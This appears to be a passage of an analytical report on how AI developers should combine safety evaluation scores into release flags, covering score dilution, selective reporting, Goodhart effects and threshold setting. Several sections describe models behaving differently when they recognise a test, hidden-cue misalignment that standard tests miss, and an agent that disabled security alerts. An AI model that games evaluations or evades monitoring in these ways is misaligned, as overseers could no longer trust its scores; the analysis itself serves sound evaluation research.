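Adding an "or" condition increased both detection and false alarms in the two fields that tested one. The override in Portsmouth increased detection slightly, but most of its extra calls were false alarms. The genotoxicity battery detected more carcinogens than any of its tests alone, but it also wrongly flagged at least three quarters of non-carcinogens.

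Combinations improved on their best single part more in some fields than in others. NEWS clearly did better than single-sign rules at matched false-alarm rates, while batteries of cell tests barely improved on the Ames test and a count of economic flags only equalled the best indicator. One likely reason is that each vital sign adds some new information about the same decline. The mammalian cell tests partly repeat one another, and each wrongly flags more than half of harmless chemicals.

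In hospitals and finance, the best measure also depended on the outcome being predicted. Heart rate was the best predictor of infection in maternity patients but not of deterioration, and house prices helped to predict an overheating economy but not a debt crisis. Maternity patients and other patients could need different thresholds, as could countries inside and outside the euro area. A developer should therefore be cautious about applying one threshold to very different AI systems, or about using an evaluation that predicts one harm to predict another.

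None of these studies tested a set of measures that each concerned a different harm. The theoretical case for the any-threshold rule is strongest for such sets, so its poor record in hospitals and toxicology does not settle whether developers should use it across different AI harms. AI developers can also train a system to score just below a published threshold, whereas publishing a threshold doesn't change a chemical's effect on bacteria.

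## What happens when developers or models adapt to the rule?

A developer that wants to release a system has a reason to avoid the risk flag, and can often do so without making the system safer. It can lower an average by adding tests on which the system scores low. Under an any-threshold rule, reducing one high score or running fewer tests can be enough to avoid the flag. Both rules fail if the system behaves better on every test than it does in real use.

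Scores can become misleading in three ways. A developer can choose which tests to run and which results to report, or train the system specifically for the tests. A system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, even if its developer wants accurate results.

### Choosing which tests to run

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on a hacking test and 0.2 on three other tests. The any-threshold rule has a threshold of 0.8 and the averaging rule has a threshold of 0.3, so both flag the system. The table shows the effect of four separate changes:

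| Change | Highest score | Mean | Any score ≥ 0.8? | Mean ≥ 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.375 | Flag | Flag |
| Add six easy tests that score 0.05 each | 0.90 | 0.18 | Flag | No flag |
| Lower the hacking score to 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.35 | No flag | Flag |
| Lower the three other scores to 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.26 | Flag | No flag |
| Leave out the hacking test | 0.20 | 0.20 | No flag | No flag |

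The six easy tests halve the mean even though the system is as good at hacking as before. Two would have been enough. If n scores add up to S and the threshold on the average is T, the developer avoids the flag by adding m tests that each score e (with e below T), where:

m > (S − nT) / (T − e)

In the example, this is (1.5 − 1.2) / (0.3 − 0.05) = 1.2. Dilution can happen without bad intentions, since adding tests usually looks thorough.

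Giving each danger a fixed share of the average limits the problem, because extra chemistry tests then can't reduce the weight of hacking. But adding one easy hacking test with a score of 0.05 would still lower the hacking average from 0.9 to 0.475. A rule that averages the tests for each danger and then applies a threshold to each average has the same weakness.

Under the any-threshold rule, an extra test can add a flag but never remove one, so a developer that wants to avoid a flag does best to run as few tests as possible. In the earlier example with six independent evaluations, the rule detected 74% of harmful systems that scored 3 points higher on one unknown evaluation. If the developer ran only three of the six, chosen at random, and kept the same thresholds, detection would fall to about 38%. The false-alarm rate would also fall, from 5% to 2.5%, and the developer could present that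 as an improvement.

The obvious remedy is a fixed list of tests, with a missing result counted as unresolved rather than safe, though the list can cover only the dangers its makers thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that people who plan tests are likely to overlook some threats, and that AI systems may develop unexpected abilities.

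A fixed list also doesn't determine how hard the testers try. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When another project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They conclude that a test can show that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

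High and low scores are therefore not equally informative about what a system can do, which is an argument for the any-threshold rule. But the rule still treats a system as safe if all its scores are low, even if little effort went into the tests.

### Repeating a test until the system passes

Developers can also exploit chance variation by running an evaluation several times and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose a system exceeds its threshold in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, a developer that reports the lowest of five scores would avoid the flag 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten runs, this rises to 89%. If the noise is normally distributed, the average of all five runs would stay below the threshold only about 3% of the time.

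A developer can also test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could do this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers is better. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Developers want high scores on Chatbot Arena, which measures users' preferences. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions of a model there, and the scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above that version's true value. Under the same assumptions, a developer who chose the version with the lowest risk score would get a score about two standard deviations below its true value.

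Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, which has entered its own models on the leaderboard. They recommend permanently publishing every submitted result and limiting how many private versions each developer can have, such as three at a time. Reporting all runs would correct for the selection, but only if someone can check that the list is complete. When a developer runs a safety test on its own computers, outsiders may never know about the runs it leaves out.

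A selective choice can also stay hidden when developers disclose all their average results. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines models that make predictions about individuals, using standard datasets on topics such as credit and reoffending. With one exception, a modeller could reverse the decision about any person in the validation data while barely changing the model's overall performance. In two of the datasets, a modeller could push the prediction to an extreme value, 0.1 or 0.9, for 99.9% of people. In a dataset with only 200 people in the validation data, this worked for 30%, because each person had more influence on overall performance.

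If a model's result on one item in a 2,000-item safety test changes from perfectly safe to as harmful as possible, its average rises by only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Publishing the results for each item would reveal the change but would also give developers more detail to train against.

### Training towards the tests

Lowering the hacking score from 0.9 to 0.79 lets the system pass the any-threshold rule, although the system may be almost as dangerous as before. A developer could get this result without cheating, by training the system to be safer, testing it regularly, and stopping when it passes.

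Under the averaging rule, the developer has a reason to work on whichever score is easiest to lower. In the table above, reducing the three scores of 0.2 removes the flag while leaving the hacking score unchanged. Under the any-threshold rule, the developer has a reason to lower the high score, but only until it is just below the threshold.

In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions similar to those on Chatbot Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement on such questions, but a higher score of this kind is weak evidence that the model is better at anything else.

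Keeping the test items private stops a developer from training on the exact questions, but not on similar ones. Running a test may also reveal its items to the company that operates the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. Private items are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

### Why a correlation can weaken once a score matters

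Economists have studied this problem in work, lending and education. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for the others, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

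In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward for a measured task should be weaker when the worker's other tasks are harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. By the same logic, a flag based on four tests may lead a developer's safety staff to neglect dangers that the tests don't cover. Another remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a developer could have a separate team look for untested dangers and not judge that team by test scores.

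Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show mathematically how using a score can make it less informative. A decision maker wants to know a true value, η, but sees only a score, x:

x = η + m·β·γ

Here β is the weight that the decision maker gives the score, γ is a person's ability to manipulate it, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate in general. People change their scores more when the decision depends more on those scores. People in this model want high scores, whereas developers want low risk scores, so developers would push scores down instead of up, but the same argument applies.

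Developers differ in how much they manipulate a risk score, so a low score could come from a safe system or from a developer that is unusually good at lowering scores. If they all manipulated the score by the same amount, the decision maker could correct for it.

In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, m = 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and true value is then 1/√(1 + β²), and the decision's mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴ if the decision maker corrects for the average shift. These formulas give:

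| Weight on the score | Correlation with true value | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When nobody manipulates the score, it equals the true value, so the natural weight is 1. But using that weight leads to so much manipulation that the decisions are no better than if the decision maker had ignored the score. Repeatedly re-estimating the weight from new data can make it settle at 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59. Once people have adjusted to 0.59, an estimate from the latest data will be 0.74, and the decision maker has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway.

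Once a score affects releases, a per-measure correlation calculated earlier may therefore be too high. For example, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and compliance under jailbreaks, which could fall if developers needed low AgentHarm scores to release their models. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The correlation may hold if developers lower the score by making their systems safer, a possibility that Frankel and Kartik's model of pure manipulation doesn't include.

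Updating the rule with new data doesn't always correct the errors that manipulation causes. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an ordinary regression rule has a squared error of 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 with it. Estimating the rule again from the latest data reduces the error to 626, but the next update raises it to 4,332, and after 1,000 updates it is 11,612. The size of these errors depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the simulation shows that repeated updates can move back and forth between bad rules instead of settling on a good one.

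*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several measures. In its example, two measures are equally accurate, so each gets a weight of one third if nobody manipulates them. Suppose people's ability to manipulate the second varies twice as much as their ability to manipulate the first. Ball's equations then give best weights of about 0.33 for the first and 0.26 for the second, if the decision maker can commit to a rule in advance. Accuracy also falls as people have more at stake, which is a concern for a flag that could delay a valuable product.

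Both analyses concern weighted sums, so they don't directly compare an average with an any-threshold rule. But it also matters for thresholds if some developers can manipulate scores more than others. If every developer could lower a score by 0.1 without reducing the danger, moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would restore the original flags. If some could lower it by 0.2 and others not at all, no single threshold would restore them.

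### When safety training only improves the standard tests

A system can also look safer on tests than in other situations even if no one tries to manipulate its scores. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on examples of bad behaviour. Training a model to write insecure code, for instance, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

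The researchers tried three common ways of preventing this. They mixed the bad examples with harmless ones, trained the model on harmless conversations afterwards, or reworded the training requests so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable. They then tested the models with standard questions and with versions that contained cues from the training data. The table gives the share of answers that showed broader misbehaviour:

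| Intervention | Model | Standard questions | With cues from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Reword requests as educational | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

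After the extra training on harmless conversations, misbehaviour was rare even with the cues. After rewording the requests, GPT-4.1 still had a clear problem with cued questions, but GPT-4o misbehaved in only 0.3% of answers to the same kind of question.

If none of the tests contains the cue that triggers the misbehavior, every score can be low and neither rule will raise a flag. A test that does contain the cue may still hide the problem if it reports only an average. If 1% of the items had the cue and the model misbehaved on 22.3% of them, those failures would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Scoring those items separately would reveal the problem, and an any-threshold rule could then flag it.

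It is hard to know which cues to test. Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know which training examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching through every possible cue may be impractical. More varied tests would be more likely to find unknown cues, but it is unclear whether they would do so reliably.

The experiments used small-scale training without reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that did use reinforcement learning. In that work, further safety training removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents' work. The interventions can still be worthwhile because they often reduce misbehaviour overall, but a developer may mistake good results on the standard tests for proof that the problem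 has gone.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUC above 0.7 for all six models studied. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

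A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily act differently. The clearest evidence that recognition can matter comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they introduced reasoning about being in a test.

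Other results suggest that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between the two settings in only five of 25 models, and another in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models refuse more often when they mention a test, but this is a correlation. Models may notice tests most easily when a request is obviously dangerous, and they might have refused such requests anyway.

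The answer may also depend on what kind of recognition researchers measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind was measured.

When a system does behave differently because it recognises a test, all its scores can fall at once. Suppose a system would score 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 if the tests reflected real use. Both rules would flag it at the thresholds from the beginning of this section. If it recognises every test and its scores halve, the highest is 0.45 and the mean is 0.26, so neither rule flags it. A k-of-n rule with a threshold of 0.8 for each score would also miss it.

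More tests help only if they differ in ways that affect whether the system recognises them. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of recognising each of six tests. If those chances are independent, there is a 74% chance that it will fail to recognise at least one. If the tests share a telltale format, so that the system recognises all or none, the chance is only 20%. One unrecognised test might be enough to trigger the any-threshold rule, but the average would still include the misleadingly low scores from the recognised tests.

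Outside evaluators could use tests that the developer hasn't seen, and they have less reason to want a low score. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators who test for misuse must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators could gain an advantage over attackers through access to versions without safety training, or permission to train the model further. Further training can also reveal abilities that a model hides, but it requires examples of the task, which evaluators won't have if humans can't do the task. Using outside evaluators doesn't by itself prevent a model from recognising tests, since it may recognise theirs as easily as the developer's.

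Designing tests to resemble real use is a more direct way to make them harder for models to recognise. A detector classified OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model an opportunity to attack a power grid or escape its developer's control, so a test that does may be easier to recognise.

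## How should a rule be chosen, set and tested?

Each decision behind a rule depends on the one before it. A developer first names the harm and the outcome that will count as it. The developer then works out whether its evaluations measure separate routes to the harm or one underlying tendency, and weighs the consequences of missing a harmful system against those of a false alarm. It sets the thresholds before seeing any results, then tests the rule on systems it did not use to set them.

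### Naming the harm and the outcome

To test a risk flag, the developer has to define the harm it predicts as an event that people can record, such as "someone uses the system to break into a company's network within a year of release." "Helps with cyberattacks" is too vague to check later. The developer also has to decide who will look for these events, because the data will show no harm if nobody looks for it.

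Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report on a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the outcome is the stronger classifier's label, these figures support claims about how often the two programs agree, not about how many attacks the method caught. The method flags conversations rather than whole systems, but a report on a system flag could usefully follow the same format by giving the outcome, the false-alarm rate and a separate detection rate for the worst cases.

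### Separate routes or one tendency

The any-threshold rule detects more when a danger shows up in one score, and the average detects more when the danger is spread over many. To find out which case applies, a developer has to write down how the harm would happen.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, notes in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* that an attack can usually succeed by several routes, each requiring its own combination of abilities. Under the resulting rule, a system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one route. For example, skill at writing deceptive emails is not enough for an autonomous attack on a large company's network, but the risk rises sharply if the system also knows the basics of exploiting software flaws and moving through a network.

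Irregular also converts success rates into levels. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and find the hardest level at which the system succeeds in at least a set share of attempts, such as 10%. A system that succeeds in 95%, 60%, 12% and 1% of attempts at levels 1 to 4 is at level 3. Adding easy tasks would raise its average success rate of 42% but would not change its level.

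If several evaluations are supposed to measure one tendency, their scores should correlate across systems. If the scores barely correlate, the evaluations probably measure separate dangers or are very noisy, and the developer should find out which before averaging them.

### What a miss costs

Let p be the probability that a system is harmful, given its scores. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the system has an expected cost of p·M, because it does damage only if it is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F, because the flag is a mistake only if it is harmless. Flagging is cheaper when p·M > (1 − p)·F, which rearranges to:

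flag if p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a 1/51 probability that the system is harmful, or about 2%. The developer should then flag even a system that is 97% likely to be harmless.

The formula assumes that a flag prevents all of the harm. If the safeguards that follow a flag prevent only half of it, flagging has half the benefit and the cutoff rises to 1/26, or 3.8%.

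Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues similarly, but without numbers. It concludes that existing tests make it plausible that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but are not strong evidence that they can. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in activating stronger precautions.

Whoever decides how bad a missed risk is compared with a needless delay largely determines the rule. A developer bears most of the harm from a needless delay, while other people would suffer most of the damage from a missed risk, so a developer that counted only its own losses would set the cutoff too high.

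### From a flag to a probability

In the earlier example, with six independent evaluations and one large rise, the any-threshold rule detected 74% of harmful systems with a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 systems (2%) are harmful. The rule flags about 15 of them and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 23% of its flags are right. That is far above the 2% cutoff, so acting on a flag is justified even though the flag is probably wrong.

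Nobody knows the true base rate for AI systems, but the decision may not depend on it much. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.74/0.05 = 14.8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.26/0.95 = 0.27. With a cutoff of 2%, it is right to act on either result as long as the base rate is between about 0.14% and 6.8%. Below that range, even a flagged system is safe enough to release, and above it, even a system that passes is too risky.

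### When to investigate and when to block

A developer could run a second test on every flagged system before acting. Suppose this test detects 90% of harmful systems with 5% false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first rule's. It would confirm 13.3 of the 14.8 flagged systems that are harmful and 2.5 of the 49 that are harmless. About 85% of confirmed flags would be right, but the two stages together would detect only 67% of harmful systems.

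Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs. The table counts a false alarm as 1 and shows the total for 1,000 systems:

| Policy | Harmful systems missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 20 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Block every flagged system | 5.2 | 49 | 101 | 309 |
| Block only confirmed flags | 6.7 | 2.5 | 69 | 336 |
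| Block everything | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, using the second test to clear systems makes matters worse. A system that fails the first test and passes the second still has a 3.1% chance of being harmful, which is above the 2% cutoff, so the developer should block it anyway. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the cutoff is 9%, and passing the second test is enough to clear the system.

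A flag should therefore start an investigation if a reassuring result could bring the probability below the cutoff and the developer can keep the system from doing damage in the meantime. If no available test could lower the probability that far, the flag should block release until the developer has changed the system or its safeguards. An investigation may still be worthwhile in that case because it can show what to change.

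Samadi's *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* describes how Anthropic compares models using automated tests and may then run more expensive trials on those close to a boundary. These trials add little if they wrongly flag the same systems as the first test. If half of the 49 wrongly flagged systems also failed the second test, only 35% of confirmed flags would be right, instead of 85%.

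### Fixing thresholds before seeing results

Almost any score can look acceptable after the results are in. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator thezvi, raises this problem about a biology exercise in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the next biology threshold, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

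*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, even though those results often seem strong. The reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) would help outsiders check, because it covers what an evaluation tests and how its results inform decisions. A developer could go further and publish a dated statement of the rule, the thresholds and how it will treat missing results before testing starts.

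In March 2026, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour and the statistical tests they would use to judge them. In April, still before looking at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from their improved simulation. They later found two errors in the registered figures for the rival methods. One was a rate of 267.7 cases per 100,000 replies that they had copied as 74. Both errors had favoured their own method. They published the results before and after correction, so readers can see how much difference the errors made.

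A test's threshold may need to differ from the rate that would be worrying in real use, because a test can rank systems usefully and still give the wrong rate for each. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on one test also tended to behave better in production. But models that reasoned a lot about how they were being overseen respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases.

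### Testing the rule on other systems

A rule usually performs better on the systems its makers used to set it than on new ones. Suppose a developer tries 20 rules on ten harmful systems, and each rule would detect 60% of such systems in the long run. If the rules' results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one rule will detect nine or ten of the systems. The developer would probably choose that rule, but it would still detect only about 60% of new harmful systems.

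The same problem affects the tests themselves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), an AI safety expert says that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. Writing about Anthropic's Claude 4 models in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist suspects that developers in effect repeat this cycle until enough tests pass. If so, the released version is certain to pass most of the tests, whether or not it is safe. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some evaluations out of the cycle and using them once, at the end.

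Even an unbiased test on new systems gives an imprecise estimate of a rule's detection rate if few of those systems are harmful. If a rule detects 8 out of 10 harmful systems, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. A rule with a true rate of 44% would still detect eight or more out of ten about 2.5% of the time. With 80 detections out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. But if 2% of systems are harmful, finding 100 harmful ones requires following about 5,000 systems.

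False-alarm rates are easier to estimate than detection rates because harmless systems are more common. Even so, 5 false alarms among 100 harmless systems give an interval of about 2% to 11%. At a base rate of 2%, 7% of flags would be correct if the detection and false-alarm rates were both at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, and 55% would be correct if both were at the favourable ends.

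### Related versions and near misses

How much evidence related models provide depends on how similar their results are. If n systems come in families of m versions each, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation is:

effective number of systems = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty systems in four families of five, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.8, provide about as much information as 4.8 independent systems. At the extreme, two names can refer to the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, differ only in their safeguards, so they count as one system in a study of what the underlying model can do. A fair test also keeps all versions of a model in the same group, either for setting thresholds or for testing them. If the developer sets thresholds on one version and tests them on the next, it is partly testing the rule on the system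 used to set it.

Less serious events can provide more outcomes for testing a rule. OpenAI publishes cases of misbehaviour from its own use of its models, such as an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. A developer could grade such events 0 for no incident, 1 for an attempt that a safeguard stopped, 2 for minor damage and 3 for serious harm. Suppose that only three systems in a study caused serious harm but 40 had an incident of some kind. If the rule flagged 32 of those 40, the interval for its detection rate would be 64% to 91%, much narrower than any interval based on three cases.

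That interval applies to incidents in general. Serious harm may have different causes from other incidents, so the developer should also report the detection rate for each grade, however uncertain it is. Incident counts also depend on monitoring, because a company that watches its systems closely will record more near misses than one that doesn't. Counting incidents per million conversations, under the same monitoring, makes systems easier to compare.

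### Comparing two rules on the same data

Evaluators should first set both rules to the same false-alarm rate, using systems that they then exclude from the comparison. They should then apply both rules to the same new systems. Only the harmful systems that one rule flags and the other misses can show which rule detects more.

Suppose an any-threshold rule detects 28 of 40 harmful systems and an average detects 24. Both detect the same 20, so the any-threshold rule alone detects 8 and the average alone detects 4. If the rules were equally good, each of these 12 disagreements would be as likely to favor one rule as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would happen 39% of the time. The four-system lead is therefore weak evidence that the any-threshold rule is better. The false-alarm rates on the new systems also need checking, since they may no longer match.

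Williams and colleagues used a paired test for forecasts of rates. In nine categories of prohibited content, they took the difference in error between their simulation and OpenAI's existing evaluation. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to have the opposite sign, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely combinations of signs. In the registered analysis, only 3 of the 512 favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did. After corrections, 24 did, or 4.7%. They caution against treating the corrected result as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes.

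A sensitivity check shows how many verdicts depend on arbitrary choices. In the earlier table of real scores, the any-threshold rule flagged four models at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.77 would clear two of them, Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral Large. Under the averaging rule, giving AgentHarm twice the weight of the other tests would flag those two models and clear Llama 3.1 8B. When such small changes alter so many verdicts, the data do not show which rule is better.

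Both rules should also beat the naive forecast that each new version will turn out like the one before. If that is true of nine out of ten versions, the forecast is right 90% of the time without any evaluations, although it never predicts a new danger. It can be hard to beat, and OpenAI's simulation did not beat it overall.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) is about tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises the company's three priorities as defining the measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. Seemingly minor choices, such as the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test, can change results, which is another reason for sensitivity checks.

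Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a rule for combining responses within a simulated conversation, under which a model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate response at any point. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Averaging over the responses could hide the one that helped the scam.

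Failing a conversation when any one of its responses fails is an any-threshold rule, so false alarms accumulate as conversations get longer. If an AI grader wrongly fails 1% of acceptable responses and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 9.6% of conversations with ten acceptable responses. At an error rate of 5%, it will wrongly fail 40%. Checking the grader against human judgments therefore matters more for long conversations.

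Anthropic also wants developers to measure both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Averaging the two rates would be a mistake because a model that refuses everything scores 0% for harmful compliance and 100% for needless refusal, while a model that agrees to everything scores the reverse, so both average 50%. Refusal isn't always the safer error, since someone in a suicidal crisis may need support and a referral to human help.

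These recommendations make each score more trustworthy but don't cover how to combine scores from several evaluations. A developer that followed them and found one high score among five would still need a rule. It would also have to decide how to combine a strong ability to hack, which other tests measure, with a weak tendency to help hackers.

### GovAI's proposal to score predictions

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published in 2024 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a way to test how well developers understand their own evaluations. A regulator might use it before approving a release. The developer submits its evaluation results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task with more varied inputs. The developer reads a detailed description of the new tests but cannot run them. It predicts whether the model will succeed at each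 one, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results.

If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could request more evaluations, require closer monitoring, or block release until the predictions improve. But chance can be higher than 50%. If the model fails 90% of the new tests, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Chan suggests instead comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used in training.

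Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more damage than overestimating it, but a regulator that punished only underestimates would encourage developers to predict danger in every case. Chan therefore suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

It is unclear whether the exercise would be worth the effort. Running a wider range of tests might give as much reassurance, and if all developers predict equally badly, the scores won't distinguish between them. Success would also show only that a developer can predict the results of other tests. Williams and colleagues, who cite the proposal, went further by comparing their forecasts with behaviour in real use.

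Chan leaves open what counts as good performance, and defining it raises the problem of combining scores again. A developer that got 19 of 20 predictions right would be 95% accurate, even if its one mistake was predicting that the model could not help make a chemical weapon. A regulator could set a separate standard for each danger, or ask the developer to predict the combined flag as well as the individual results.
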